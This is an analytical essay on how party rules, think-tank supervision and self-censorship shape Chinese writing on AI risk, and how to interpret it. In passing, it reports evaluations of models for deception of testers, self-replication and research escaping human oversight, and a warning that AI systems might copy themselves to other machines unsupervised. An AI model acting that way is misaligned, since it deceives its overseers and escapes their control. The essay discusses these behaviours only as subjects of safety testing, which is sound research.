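# Political constraints on Chinese AI safety analysis and how to read it

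## Who writes Chinese analysis of AI risk

Chinese think tanks, state laboratories and university institutes publish a growing body of writing on the risks of artificial intelligence. Some of it covers harms that AI already causes, such as biased outputs and breaches of privacy. Some covers frontier AI risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable systems, for example through help with biological or chemical weapons or a loss of human control over the AI. Foreign governments, AI companies and researchers read this writing for clues to how seriously China, the main competitor of the United States in advanced AI, takes these dangers. The texts are hard to interpret because their authors work inside the party-state (the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs) or under its supervision. When a Chinese institute warns that AI may escape human control, the warning may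 be the authors' own judgement, what their superiors want in print, or a message meant for foreigners.

Wording alone rarely shows whether a Chinese text on AI risk gives its author's own view or repeats the leadership's. At the 2026 World AI Forum, Xi Jinping, China's president and the party's general secretary, called for measures "to forestall loss of control", as translated in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American AI safety institute. An institute that raises the subject after that speech may only be echoing him. But the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that researchers at one major state-affiliated think tank accepted loss of control as a risk and ranked it a medium-to-low priority, because they thought it unlikely in the near term. Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing noted in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence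 Risks (Part II)* (2025) that Chinese writing had no established definition of "loss of control" as applied to AI. The easiest way to start telling such texts apart is to find out who employs the author and whom the employer answers to.

### Three kinds of think tank

The *China Think Tank Directory* for 2022 listed 1,928 active institutes, most of them public bodies, according to *Whispering advice, roaring praises* (Grünberg and Stec, 2024), a study for MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China. *Chinese Think Tanks in the Xi Jinping Era*, a paper from CSEP, a research institute in New Delhi, gives the same figure alongside a count of 429 for 2012. The earlier count comes from a different index, so part of the increase may reflect a different way of counting. The increase has not brought franker advice, and experts in the South China Morning Post's *China's think tanks need to do more*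 said that these groups now give decision-makers fewer "constructive comments".

Grünberg and Stec sort the institutes by how tightly they are bound to public administration.

An official think tank is a unit of a party or government body, led by a party secretary who holds a rank in the state bureaucracy. The usual example is the Development Research Center of the State Council, China's cabinet, which advises on economic and social policy. Official status gives an institute the shortest path to decision-makers and, in the Center's case, data that few others can get, but it takes away most of the freedom to disagree in public. Staff may argue quite openly among themselves, and they write internal reports (*neican*) that circulate only among officials, but outsiders do not see those arguments.

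A semi-official think tank belongs to a public organisation such as a university or an industry association. It has more say over its own topics, but the parent body can still intervene. The Chongyang Institute for Financial Studies at Renmin University in Beijing, for example, is mostly privately funded. The university's party committee probably leaves its daily work alone, but it can veto an activity or open party disciplinary proceedings.

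A civil think tank has no public parent institution. It registers with the Ministry of Civil Affairs and raises its own money, often through commercial work. No ministry or university directs it day to day, but it has the least direct effect on policy of any type of think tank, and poor access to data can hamper its research. It is still supervised, and rules that the party issued in 2015 press think tanks of every kind to serve its policies. Wu (2025), in *Think Tanks in China's Foreign Policymaking*, a brief from the National University of Singapore, describes foreign policy institutes as having "guided autonomy". Many present themselves as academic or non-governmental, but the party still directs diplomacy. Foreign analysts argue most about the Center for China and Globalization, which calls itself the country's largest independent think tank.

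Readers can infer something about how an author works, and roughly how much the author knows of official thinking, from the type of institute. They cannot infer whether the author is writing honestly or following a script. The people who know most about what leaders believe about AI are often those with the least freedom to publish it.

### The bodies that write about AI

A few institutions produce most of the Chinese texts on AI risk that foreigners read, and some of these institutions are laboratories that only loosely fit the three types.

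The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is clearly an official body. On the website of GSA, a trade body for the mobile industry, it describes itself as an institute directly under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that serves as a think tank for the government and a platform for industry. Its main readers are therefore officials and companies. According to CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese policy texts, CAICT often publishes white papers on technical standards and AI. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey that runs to October 2024, covers Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. It reports that CAICT's testing platform, Fangsheng, checks a model's answers for gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order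 and morality". The platform also checks for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations", which may reflect concern about loss of control. A single CAICT safety score can therefore combine political acceptability with frontier AI risk, and the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, doesn't distinguish between them.

CAICT's double role shows in what it publishes. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, three leading Chinese developers, and placed 13 of them at medium risk or lower. ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese writing on AI, found the tests intriguing but pointed out that CAICT leaves the models' names out of most of the results. CAICT needs companies to volunteer for its tests, so it has an obvious motive to withhold the names. Its analysis still has substance. According to another issue of ChinAI,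 CAICT's 2025 report on AI safety lists "value alignment lapses", in which a system's aims fail to match human ones, among the "unknown risks" of fast-improving models.

Two more official institutes work on international affairs, where AI is one subject among many. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) belongs to the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence and political security service. CSIS describes CICIR both as a think tank affiliated with the ministry and as one of its bureaus, which would make it part of the ministry itself. The US government Open Source Center's *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011) says that Chinese media rarely acknowledge the connection and that CICIR's main subject is the United States. CICIR's public output is mostly its journal, *Contemporary International Relations*, but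 it presumably writes first for the ministry.

The government affiliation of the China Institute of International Studies (CIIS) is more public. A profile from the Belt and Road Studies Network (BRSN, 2019) describes it as the think tank of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and MERICS confirms that the ministry runs it directly and draws its leaders from former ambassadors. CIIS publishes a journal, *China International Studies*, and an almost annual blue book on the international situation, but much of its research never becomes public. Its English pages lag years behind the Chinese ones, which suggests that it writes mainly for the ministry and that foreign readers are a much lower priority.

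The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) are close to the semi-official type. The government backs both, and both develop AI as well as study its dangers. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the Shanghai laboratory exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry and produce technical breakthroughs, and safety is not its stated focus. It still publishes a lot of safety work, including benchmarks, policy papers and long technical reports. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assesses frontier risks in English, so its likely readers include researchers abroad. The 21 names on its title page include Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director.

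BAAI trains large models and runs an evaluation platform, but according to the survey, its biggest contribution to AI safety is bringing people together. Its yearly conference has included a forum on AI safety with Chinese and foreign speakers. In 2024 BAAI co-hosted the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series in which mostly Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements about the risks. BAAI's audience on AI safety is largely other scientists.

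Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), whose glossary is mentioned above, is semi-official because of its university. Its website says it "serves China's foreign policy and national security endeavors", and offering policy suggestions has been one of its two declared aims since its founding in November 2018. It also writes for foreigners, often in two languages. By a count CISS published in August 2026, it has held 14 rounds of Track 2 dialogue on AI (talks between experts without officials) with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019. In a recent report, CISS stressed that Chinese and American experts still discuss loss of control, cyber threats and biological risks despite the tension between their governments. That claim is informative, but it also promotes CISS's own dialogue.

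Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance and publishes the English newsletter *AI Safety in China*, is harder to classify than the other institutions. It calls itself a social enterprise, which puts it closest to the civil type, but that label does not match any of the usual legal forms (company, private non-corporate entity, association, foundation), so its exact obligations to the state are hard to determine from outside. It also works with official bodies. In March 2024 it joined CAICT in a public call for examples of good practice in managing frontier AI risk. Much of what English readers know about the other institutions comes from its summaries, so its choice of what to summarise matters more than its size would suggest.

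An analyst's current employer only partly explains their views, because analysts move between institutions and meet often. Da Wei, who directs CISS, took his doctorate at CICIR and worked there for over two decades, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' short biography, *Da Wei*. A text from a university centre may therefore come from someone who spent most of their career at an institute of the MSS. CISS's seminar on frontier AI risk and Chinese-American cooperation on 18 May 2026 included participants from CAICT, the Chinese military's National Defense University and Alibaba's overseas policy research centre. Agreement between two such institutions is therefore weak evidence that they reached a view separately.

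### Why professors count for more than company heads

Technology executives often dominate the public debate over AI policy in the United States, but senior scientists and other academics have the stronger voice in China, Sheehan (2024) argued in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He gives two reasons. Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate, and officials fill government advisory bodies with academics, whom they consult as they develop policy. When Sheehan wrote, much of the Chinese technical work on frontier safety also came from university groups, and the leading companies published little.

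Scholars and officials share a career system, which gives scholars a path to promotion with no equivalent for company founders. Yin Hejun, for instance, went from deputy party secretary of the Chinese Academy of Sciences to minister of science and technology.

Gao Wen directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed institution in Shenzhen with close military links. As of August 2024, he was the only scientist to have led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body. In 2021 he and his co-authors wrote that an AI able to improve itself repeatedly could far surpass human abilities, and that the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. Sheehan points out that the argument was familiar to researchers elsewhere, but it mattered in China because of who signed it. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and winner of the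 Turing Award, the highest honour in the field, gave similar warnings more weight from 2023.

The best evidence that academics have influenced official language involves Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar of technology policy. In September 2021, an expert committee he chaired issued ethical norms for the science ministry, including a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023, used nearly the same words. Sheehan thinks the leadership adopted a principle that began in one ministry's expert committee. The sequence fits his view but doesn't prove it. Party leaders had for years asked for AI that was "controllable", by which, on Sheehan's account, they seem to have meant controlled by the Chinese state. The experts may have been adapting the leaders' vocabulary as much as giving them a new idea.

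Some company heads take part in the discussion of AI risk. Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, signed the Beijing scientists' statement in March 2024, and two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the safety commitments that AI developers made at a summit in Seoul. Firms also work with CAICT through the industry alliance it manages. But foreign readers who want to know what officials are hearing about AI risk will usually learn more from Tsinghua professors than from company founders.

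That same closeness makes the professor harder to interpret. A scholar who sits on a ministry's committee could lose that position, and has helped write phrases that later appear in policy. Scholars can still disagree openly, and at least on how urgent AI risk is, they had no single line to follow at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. Gao called human-level AI a distant possibility there, while Yao and Zhou Bowen urged a quick shift of research towards safety.

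Most of these authors face three pressures at once: Party requirements, self-censorship and signalling abroad. Party requirements are heaviest for bodies like CIIS and CICIR, whose parent ministries appoint their leaders and commission their work. Self-censorship means leaving out or softening one's views to avoid punishment or a lost opportunity. It can happen without orders and can affect professors as easily as officials. Signalling abroad matters most for texts in English and for bodies that exist partly to meet foreigners, such as CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed CnAISDA's official backing mainly to a wish to take part in global discussions.

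## What the party requires of think tanks

Alignment, the word Grünberg and Stec use for what the party demands of think tanks, is a formal duty. An institute must serve the party's decisions and keep its public work within the party's political line. (The "value alignment" of AI systems is unrelated.)

The duty differs from censorship, in which an editor, an official or a platform removes a text, and from agreement, in which the author holds the party's view. A researcher at a ministry's institute might open a paper with Xi's call to forestall loss of control because the institute's superiors expect its papers to connect their subject to what the leadership has said. No censor need have touched the paper, and the researcher may think the danger serious, remote or silly. Authors who share the party's aims can still be censored, since even a loyal article can come out at a bad moment.

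### The 2015 Opinions

The fullest statement of the duty is in the Opinions on "new-type think tanks with Chinese characteristics", which the general offices of the party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in January 2015. DigiChina's *CCP General Office and State Council General Office Opinions* (2015) has the full text in Chinese and an unedited English translation. These Opinions are instructions to the bureaucracy rather than a statute, and their last paragraph leaves ministries and localities to write detailed rules. How strictly the Opinions constrain an institute depends a good deal on who supervises it.

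Several of the 26 clauses directly affect what a think tank can write. Clause 5 lists party leadership as the first basic principle and calls for "Party management of think tanks". Clause 24 makes the supervising bodies responsible for ensuring that everything a think tank does conforms to "the Party line, principles and policies". Formally, that covers seminars and foreign trips as well as reports.

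Clause 6 defines think tanks partly by their service to official decisions, and clause 5 directs them to work on topics that the party and state urgently need. Under clause 12, government research offices announce what they want to know and steer institutes towards it with tenders, purchases and direct commissions. Clause 16 bars institutes from publishing commissioned work without permission, or results that involve national security, scientific secrets or commercial secrets. Much of frontier AI risk falls under one of those headings. Findings about cyberattacks or biological weapons involve national security, and tests of a company's unreleased model could involve its commercial secrets. This rule, along with CAICT's need for volunteers, may help explain why CAICT's 2025 test results omit model names.

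Clause 22 gives think tanks a role in guiding public opinion by explaining the party's theory, interpreting policy and helping to calm public feeling. The clause ends with the document's most useful line for a foreign reader, a call for "research without forbidden zones, and propaganda with discipline". The Chinese word for propaganda, *xuanchuan*, also covers ordinary publicity, so the discipline applies to much more than slogans. A researcher can in principle study anything, but faces different rules when deciding to publish.

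Institutes must also address foreign audiences. Clause 3 calls them carriers of national soft power that should increase China's "international discourse power", the official term for the ability to set the topics, words and norms of international debate. Clause 17 asks for translations, foreign-language websites and dialogues with famous foreign institutes. It also tells officials to simplify approvals for such contact.

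The Opinions ask for more than obedience. Clause 5 encourages "bold exploration" and debate between rival policy proposals, and clause 20 would have officials compare several institutes' assessments before a major decision. Nothing suggests that these passages are insincere. The leadership knows it will make worse decisions if it hears only its own phrases repeated, but it wants to hear disagreement in private.

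### Supervision and the closure of Unirule

Enforcement is simple at official and university institutes because the parent body appoints people and can discipline them. Civil institutes have no parent body. In May 2017, nine party and government departments, including the party's publicity department and the Ministry of Public Security, issued a further Opinion to cover them. According to The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, under the Opinion each institute's internal party organisation should act as its "political core" and make suggestions on major decisions, large donations and foreign activities.

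The same year brought what Grünberg and Stec translate as a "dual responsibility management system". Besides registering with the state, a civil institute must have a sponsor, either a government unit that handles its subject or a Federation of Social Science. The sponsor reviews its ideological work, party building, staffing, seminars and foreign exchanges. Grünberg and Stec note that an institute that loses its sponsor can lose its legal registration. Clause 24 of the 2015 Opinions makes whoever manages an institute responsible for it, so an official at the sponsor gains little from a bold paper and may have to answer for it.

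The Unirule Institute of Economics is the best-known think tank closed in this tightening. Five economics professors founded it in 1993 to argue for market reforms, and it regularly ranked among the more influential institutes in the University of Pennsylvania's index. In August 2016 *A Hundred Think Tanks Bloom in China*, a collection from the European Council on Foreign Relations, still cited it as a privately funded institute that had published some of the most interesting studies of China's state economy. Three years later the authorities declared it illegal and forced it to close. The closure shows that a good reputation at home and abroad offers little protection. One case can't show how the party would treat an institute that works on AI, especially since Unirule's subject, the state's role in the economy, is far more sensitive than how to test a language model.

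Staff also need approval to meet foreign partners or to travel, and Grünberg and Stec report that the approval process has become more restrictive. They add that the revised Anti-Espionage Law, which includes controls on data, gives the state wide scope to act against people who share information. A Chinese AI expert at a foreign workshop has therefore normally received permission from superiors to attend.

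The top institutes get both closer supervision and better access to leaders. The 2015 Opinions planned a list of 50 to 100 "high-end" think tanks. The first 25 were named in December 2015, according to Hayward's *The Rise of China's New-Type Think Tanks* (2018), which draws partly on her three years as a researcher at a leading Beijing institute. Grünberg and Stec counted 29 by 2024, all of them official institutes, public universities or university institutes. CIIS, the foreign ministry's institute, is on the list. The listed institutes are tied to the party's Central Propaganda Department (now officially the "Publicity" Department), which polices public speech but, according to Hayward, also passes the institutes' reports, uncensored, straight to the top leadership.

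### Internal reports and leaders' comments

Much of an institute's standing depends on its internal reports to leaders. A leader who reads one may write a comment on it, called a *pishi*, which can be an instruction, a request for more work or a mark of approval. According to Grünberg and Stec, officials also use *pishi* to commission studies, sometimes with funding. Institutes compete for *pishi*. Hu Angang, an economist at Tsinghua, used to explain United Nations and World Bank reports to the leadership, and Li Keqiang, then premier, is said to have signed some of Hu's work.

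These rewards give an institute a reason to be accurate in its private advice, since a minister who acts on a bad forecast will remember where it came from. Commissioned work mostly stays private. Hayward describes a list of more than a hundred topics, compiled from government bureaus, from which institutes can choose. They need permission to publish the results, though they can pursue other research separately. A public paper on AI risk may therefore reflect only part of its institute's thinking, and not the part it worked on most carefully.

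Think-tank scholars told Hayward that confidentiality lets them criticise freely, and that leaders had privately urged them to do so. One prominent scholar said he had pressed top leaders to rein in corruption within the Politburo, advice they would have treated as a personal attack had he published it. These insiders have an interest in seeming brave and influential, and an anti-corruption campaign has many causes besides one scholar's report. Still, their claim that they can be frank in private is plausible, and it fits clause 22.

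Private reports to leaders can also lack candour. A *pishi* records that a leader found a report useful, but the leader may have found it useful because it supported what they already thought. Zhu Feng, a professor at Nanjing University, complained in 2016 that "too many think tanks only work to obtain leaders' endorsements", as ECFR translated him, when their real value lay in offering a range of options. Hayward herself observes that researchers in ordinary government institutes avoid unconventional ideas because they don't want to lose a promotion. Private reports are probably still more candid than public ones, but not every bland white paper has a complete and honest risk assessment behind it.

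Chinese experts may also be either more or less worried about AI than their public writing suggests, though foreign readers tend to assume they are more worried. The researchers at a state-affiliated institute mentioned earlier accepted loss of control as a risk and ranked it medium-to-low. If their institute now published a grave warning that echoed Xi, it would overstate their concern.

### How the rules could shape a paper on AI risk

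The steps below are how a team at a ministry's institute might write a paper about loss of control. They are inferred from the rules and incentives, and nobody outside has watched a paper go through them.

A think-tank team would probably start from what officials want to read. Zhao Minghao, a researcher at a centre run by the party's International Department, advised colleagues in 2016 to study leaders' speeches, find out what troubled policymakers and choose their research to match. Xi has now named loss of control of AI as a risk, so the topic is politically safe and may attract money. A wave of papers would follow whether or not anyone had become more worried. Something similar happened with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure building abroad. ECFR's editor, François Godement, thought that newer institutes often seemed simply to follow the latest trend.

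Chinese policy writing also relies on fixed official wordings, or *tifa*. A cautious author will describe the danger in words the leadership has already used, such as keeping AI "always under human control". This protects the author but makes the argument ambiguous, because the phrase covers both an engineer's power to switch a system off and the state's power over what the system may say.

The main body of the paper has to accommodate both development and security, which the party's standing formula says to coordinate. The same leadership that warns about AI also wants China to lead in it. A paper that spends ten pages on catastrophic risk is therefore likely to add that failing to develop is also a risk, or that progress will provide the means of control. Many people sincerely believe this. An author who instead thinks China will at some point have to choose between faster and safer development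 can publish a warning about the risks much more easily than a statement that China faces that choice.

The rules probably constrain policy recommendations most. Think tanks can easily recommend more standards, more state testing and a larger Chinese role in global rules, because each gives the party-state something to do. They would find it much harder to recommend an oversight body that the party doesn't control, or to discuss the risks of China's own security services using AI. Under clause 16, someone may also have to approve the text before publication, and could remove details such as company names or specific cyber findings.

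*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, first published by the Shanghai AI Laboratory in July 2025, fits this outline only in part. The researchers tested recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception, self-replication and AI research that escapes human oversight. For each area they used a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" to mark intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the team couldn't rule out that most were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

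The researchers were guided by what the laboratory calls the "AI-45° Law", the idea that safety should rise in step with capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph. This is very close to the party's formula of pairing development with security. The summary ends by urging "collective action" but names no government or regulator that should act. The choice of subject also answers an official request, since clause 9 of the 2015 Opinions asks scientific institutes for forecasting and advance assessment.

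But each of these features has another explanation. A laboratory that builds models will want safety and capability to advance together, and American companies often talk the same way. Western safety researchers would recognize the list of dangers, and technical papers often end with vague appeals to everybody. The report also recommends suspending development or deployment when a model reaches the red zone, which one would not expect from the outline. That is a strong recommendation to publish in a country that wants to lead in AI, even though it is conditional and no model had crossed the threshold. The party's rules may explain the report's framing and why it doesn't specify who should act, but they are a poor guide to its test results.

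### Where the rules leave room

The laboratory is free partly because its subject is technical. Grünberg and Stec estimate that hundreds of smaller think tanks working on technical or narrow issues can still operate relatively freely, while the political duties fall on those that debate and criticise policy. Measuring how often a model deceives its tester contradicts no official position. The same team would have less freedom if it asked whether the state should slow the industry down.

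Experts also have more freedom where the leadership hasn't made up its mind, which is probably why Gao Wen and Andrew Yao could disagree so openly in 2024. Xi's speech in 2026 has presumably reduced that freedom a little. A Chinese scholar would now need more courage to call loss of control a fantasy than to call it distant, but its timing, its probability and the right tests still seem open to debate. A paper that takes a definite position on one of those questions is better evidence of its authors' own judgement than one that affirms that the danger exists.

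Chinese scholars can criticise the think-tank system, within limits. Zhu Feng's complaint about *pishi* appeared in the Chinese-language journal of CICIR, the Ministry of State Security's institute. Zhou (2023), in *Think tanks with Chinese characteristics*, a review essay by another Nanjing University scholar, finds that China has yet to develop a competitive market in ideas or an open think-tank culture. Wang Huiyao and Miao Lü, who run the Center for China and Globalization (CCG), went further in a book from the People's Publishing House, a party publisher. *Challenges Faced by Chinese Think Tanks* (Yang, Li and Jia, 2024) translates a chapter in which Wang and Miao write of a "crisis of credibility" and say that government-founded institutes work as branches of government, which makes their objectivity hard to ensure. CCG competes with those institutes, so this criticism was partly self-promotion.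 All of these critics argue that freer think tanks would serve the country better, which keeps their criticism in line with what the party requires.

Participants expressed the frustration more directly at the seminar CCG held to launch the book. Grünberg and Stec date it to October 2023, but the translators date it to 18 August, and October seems to be when CCG published its account. The guests included Shi Yinhong and Lu Xiang, both well-known commentators on international affairs. Grünberg and Stec use the event to illustrate the community's complaints that it had become harder to get permission to meet foreigners or travel, and that those who got permission had to promote official messages, which made it difficult to persuade anyone. Eight years earlier, clause 17 had told officials to make the approvals simpler. The participants wanted looser rules so that they could argue China's case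 better, and their complaint is good evidence that the rules affect what foreigners hear.

### Western institutes have paymasters too

Chinese officials and scholars often reply that nobody's think tanks are independent. Beijing Review, a state magazine, says that French institutes have close ties to their government or the European Union and that American ones lean towards a party, so there is "no absolute independence". Hayward cites research that supports this point, finding that American think tanks must keep funders, politicians and journalists content and so seldom question the assumptions behind a debate. She notes that RAND became a non-profit corporation to disguise its closeness to the US Air Force. In Britain, institutes worked out behind closed doors which health policies officials would accept. Godement also concedes that whoever funds a think tank tends to direct its work.

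Anyone who reads a Chinese paper for its institutional interests should do the same with an American one, though the two situations differ. According to the Hoover Institution, an American think tank at Stanford University, researchers in the United States are expected to refuse money from a funder who interferes, and newspapers have exposed cases in which they did not. Hoover is describing its own profession, and the norm is surely weaker in practice. But in China interference is itself the norm, written down in the Opinions of 2015 and 2017. A Chinese civil institute that loses its sponsor may cease to exist, while an American institute that offends a donor can look for another. And when an American institute plays down a danger to please its backers, a rival with different backers can publish a reply. In China the sharpest reply may well be an internal report that only officials can read.

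## Self-censorship and what silence can show

Written rules explain only part of what is missing from Chinese papers on AI risk. Authors also censor themselves, and outsiders seldom notice because a paper doesn't show what its author chose to leave out.

Self-censorship is easier to detect in translations, because readers can compare them with the original. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of advanced AI that presents the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) as one of them. A Chinese headhunting firm translated the essay and changed "CCP" to "large state entities", according to *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), an AI Frontiers commentary from a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. Whoever made the change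 presumably knew that Amodei meant the party.

*Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* (Ito, Lim and colleagues, 2026) traces self-censorship among scholars based in China to party oversight, publisher caution and signals from peers. A paragraph may be missing because an editor removed it or a colleague advised against it, even if the author saw no risk in it.

### Why a text may leave out a risk

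If a Chinese institute's long report on the dangers of AI never mentions one that worries foreign readers, the writers may not think that danger is real, or serious enough to include. The think-tank researchers who ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority could have left it out of a short paper without hiding anything.

The authors may instead believe that officials forbid the subject. Most researchers never see a full list of forbidden subjects, so they infer what is forbidden from deleted posts, suspended accounts and the advice of colleagues. A cautious author will also avoid subjects that seem close to the forbidden ones.

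In other cases the institute or company has findings but keeps them private. Think tanks need permission to publish commissioned work, and companies have their own reasons to keep test results from customers and rivals. Their staff may still talk quite freely about the danger in general.

Silence may also mean that the leadership has not yet made clear what it wants people to say. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the party's Central Committee, issued a decision that called for "building AI safety oversight systems", as China Brief's *Survey* (2024), a study of student opinion, mentions in passing. Late that month Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the party tabloid Global Times, lost the use of his account on Weibo, China's main microblog platform. The China Media Project, which follows the Chinese press, attributes this to his unauthorised interpretation of the plenum's decision.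 If someone with Hu's experience could get this wrong, an AI researcher had good reason to wait a few weeks before explaining the clause on oversight.

These explanations lead to different expectations. Authors who see no danger should be as quiet in private, or while working abroad, as they are in print. If officials forbid a subject, the same people may raise it privately or write about it without mentioning China. Findings kept private sometimes leak, and other laboratories can often test the same models. If authors are waiting for the official line, many institutes should start writing at about the same time, within months of a leader's speech. Foreign readers can rarely check all of this, and more than one explanation may apply to the same paper.

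### Measuring what people hold back

Political scientists have tried to measure self-censorship in China with the list experiment, which lets people give a sensitive answer without saying it outright. Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, used it in an online survey of 1,602 people between April and June 2018. They randomly assigned one group to see a list of four items (neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, the police) and another to see the same list with "the central government" added. Respondents said how many of the items they trusted, but not which ones. Because the groups were assigned at random, any difference between their averages should come from the added item. If the first group trusts 2 items on average and the second trusts 2.77, about 77 per cent of people trust the central government.

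Nicholson and Huang also asked everyone the question directly, and 90.4 per cent said they trusted the central government. The list estimate was 76.7 per cent, so 13.7 points of the declared trust seem to have been insincere. People held back more as the question came closer to the top leader. The gap was only 5.3 points for local government, but 22.6 points for the removal of the presidential term limit, which had happened that March and allows Xi to stay in office indefinitely.

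Other estimates vary a good deal. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four list experiments in a web survey and found gaps of 16 to 22 points. Nicholson and Huang give 25 points for the version of that work published the following year. Two larger online surveys in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people, produced the widest gaps, averaging more than 25 points. In June, 94 per cent of respondents said they supported Xi when asked directly, but the list experiment put his support at 65 to 70 per cent. Only 8 per cent of the people who ruled out protesting said openly that fear was the reason, but the list experiment suggested that fear kept about 40 per cent of all respondents from protesting.

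An earlier face-to-face survey, from 2012–13, found a gap of only 4 points. That might mean people had less to hide then, but interviewers have reported that respondents in person sometimes count the items on their fingers, which compromises the secrecy of their answers. Online respondents may also worry about surveillance, in which case even the larger gaps are too small. Still, all of these studies find that most people who express trust in the central government or support for Xi appear to mean it. A reader who assumes that Chinese authors believe the opposite of what they write will be wrong more often than right.

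For *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (2019), Greitens and Truex wrote in spring 2018 to 1,967 social scientists who study China from outside the mainland, and 562 completed the survey. Almost half (48.9 per cent) had at some time described a project in different words while in China, 23.7 per cent had moved a project towards something less sensitive, and 15.5 per cent had dropped one. About 70 per cent called self-censorship a problem in their field. Two thirds thought their research sensitive, although most had never had any direct sign of this from the Chinese government, and one wrote of the border that "You only know when you have crossed it".

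Respondents objected to altering findings, but many thought it less wrong to stay out of public argument. Only 20 per cent said pressure from China had a very important effect on their research and publications, compared with 41 per cent for the demands of tenure and promotion. Chinese AI researchers presumably also think about their careers, and may avoid a subject because no good journal would publish work on it.

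None of these studies measured Chinese AI experts, and no comparable study of them seems to exist. A list experiment would be hard to run on them because it estimates a difference between two averages, which takes hundreds of people in each group. There are probably fewer Chinese specialists in frontier AI risk than that. The existing figures are also hard to apply to experts. Experts sign their work, which should make them more careful than anonymous respondents, but a person who exaggerates their trust in Beijing has no obvious reason to misstate how often a language model deceives its testers.

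### Deleted posts and unpublished tests

The clearest case of punished speech about AI concerns surveillance. Lao Dongyan, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University, criticised the use of facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019. FORUM-ASIA's *China* (2022), an entry in a human rights network's record of such cases, recounts that censors deleted her Weibo post against blanket surveillance under the zero-COVID policy in May 2022, and that she posted again two days later to ask for legal limits. That September her account, which had more than 400,000 followers, was empty. Chen, who covered this for the South China Morning Post, could not establish who had emptied it or why, and Lao declined to comment.

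Lao came back, and in August 2024 Weibo banned her account after she defended her criticism of a planned national internet ID, according to the China Media Project. State media also attacked her. By November 2025 she was posting again, in defence of scholars attacked over the sealing of drug-use records. Lao is unusually stubborn, and most of her colleagues will have concluded that it is safer to say less.

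Censors have also removed articles that had little to do with surveillance. In *The Missing Resistance in China’s AI Debate*, Wang (2026), a human rights researcher, lists removed articles that urged the government to allow foreign AI tools, asked whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the world, or warned that AI would lower the quality of creative work. Her one-sentence account is evidence that such removals happen, but it doesn't show how often.

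Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, repeated a South China Morning Post report in September 2025 that DeepSeek had quietly evaluated its models for frontier risks and published nothing. The report relied on unnamed sources and gave no scope or date, and DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment. Sarah Sun, who runs a non-profit on AI governance in Singapore, said that American companies publish risk assessments partly because it helps them raise money, whereas a Chinese company that advertises the dangers of its model may have trouble with regulators and investors.

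The Shanghai AI Laboratory had meanwhile published research on DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models and warned that AI systems might copy themselves to other machines without human oversight. So the subject could be discussed publicly. If the report is right, a foreign reader who found no frontier risk tests in DeepSeek's publications would have been wrong to conclude that the company didn't run any. The reader also couldn't have known the results, which may have been reassuring.

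### What circulates freely

People in China can complain publicly about many aspects of AI. Wang, a critic of the censorship, accepts that people openly discuss job losses and scams, especially when writers present them as matters of responsible governance. After a Chinese court ruled that a company could not lawfully fire a man on the grounds that AI had taken over his job, the public widely discussed the case as a question of how to balance innovation and worker protection.

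More surprisingly, Western essays about superintelligence and loss of control circulate too. The AI Frontiers commentary covers 61 Chinese sources on four of them. Amodei's essay and "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues about an American-Chinese race to build superintelligent AI, each drew more than 20 articles. "Situational Awareness", in which Leopold Aschenbrenner calls for an American Manhattan Project for AI, drew 13, and "Superintelligence Strategy", on how states might deter each other from building such systems, drew six. Most sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. The commentary puts total readership at probably more than a million for "AI 2027" and for Amodei's essay, and in the hundreds of thousands for the other two. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, discussions of Amodei's essay had nearly 280,000 views.

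About 85 per cent of the sources took no position. The commentary calls this sympathetic engagement, but a neutral summary may only mean that an editor thought the story would get clicks. The sample also leaves out any article that censors deleted before the count. Even so, The Paper, a state media outlet, published material about two of the essays, which would be strange if the authorities wanted to keep the idea of uncontrollable AI from the public.

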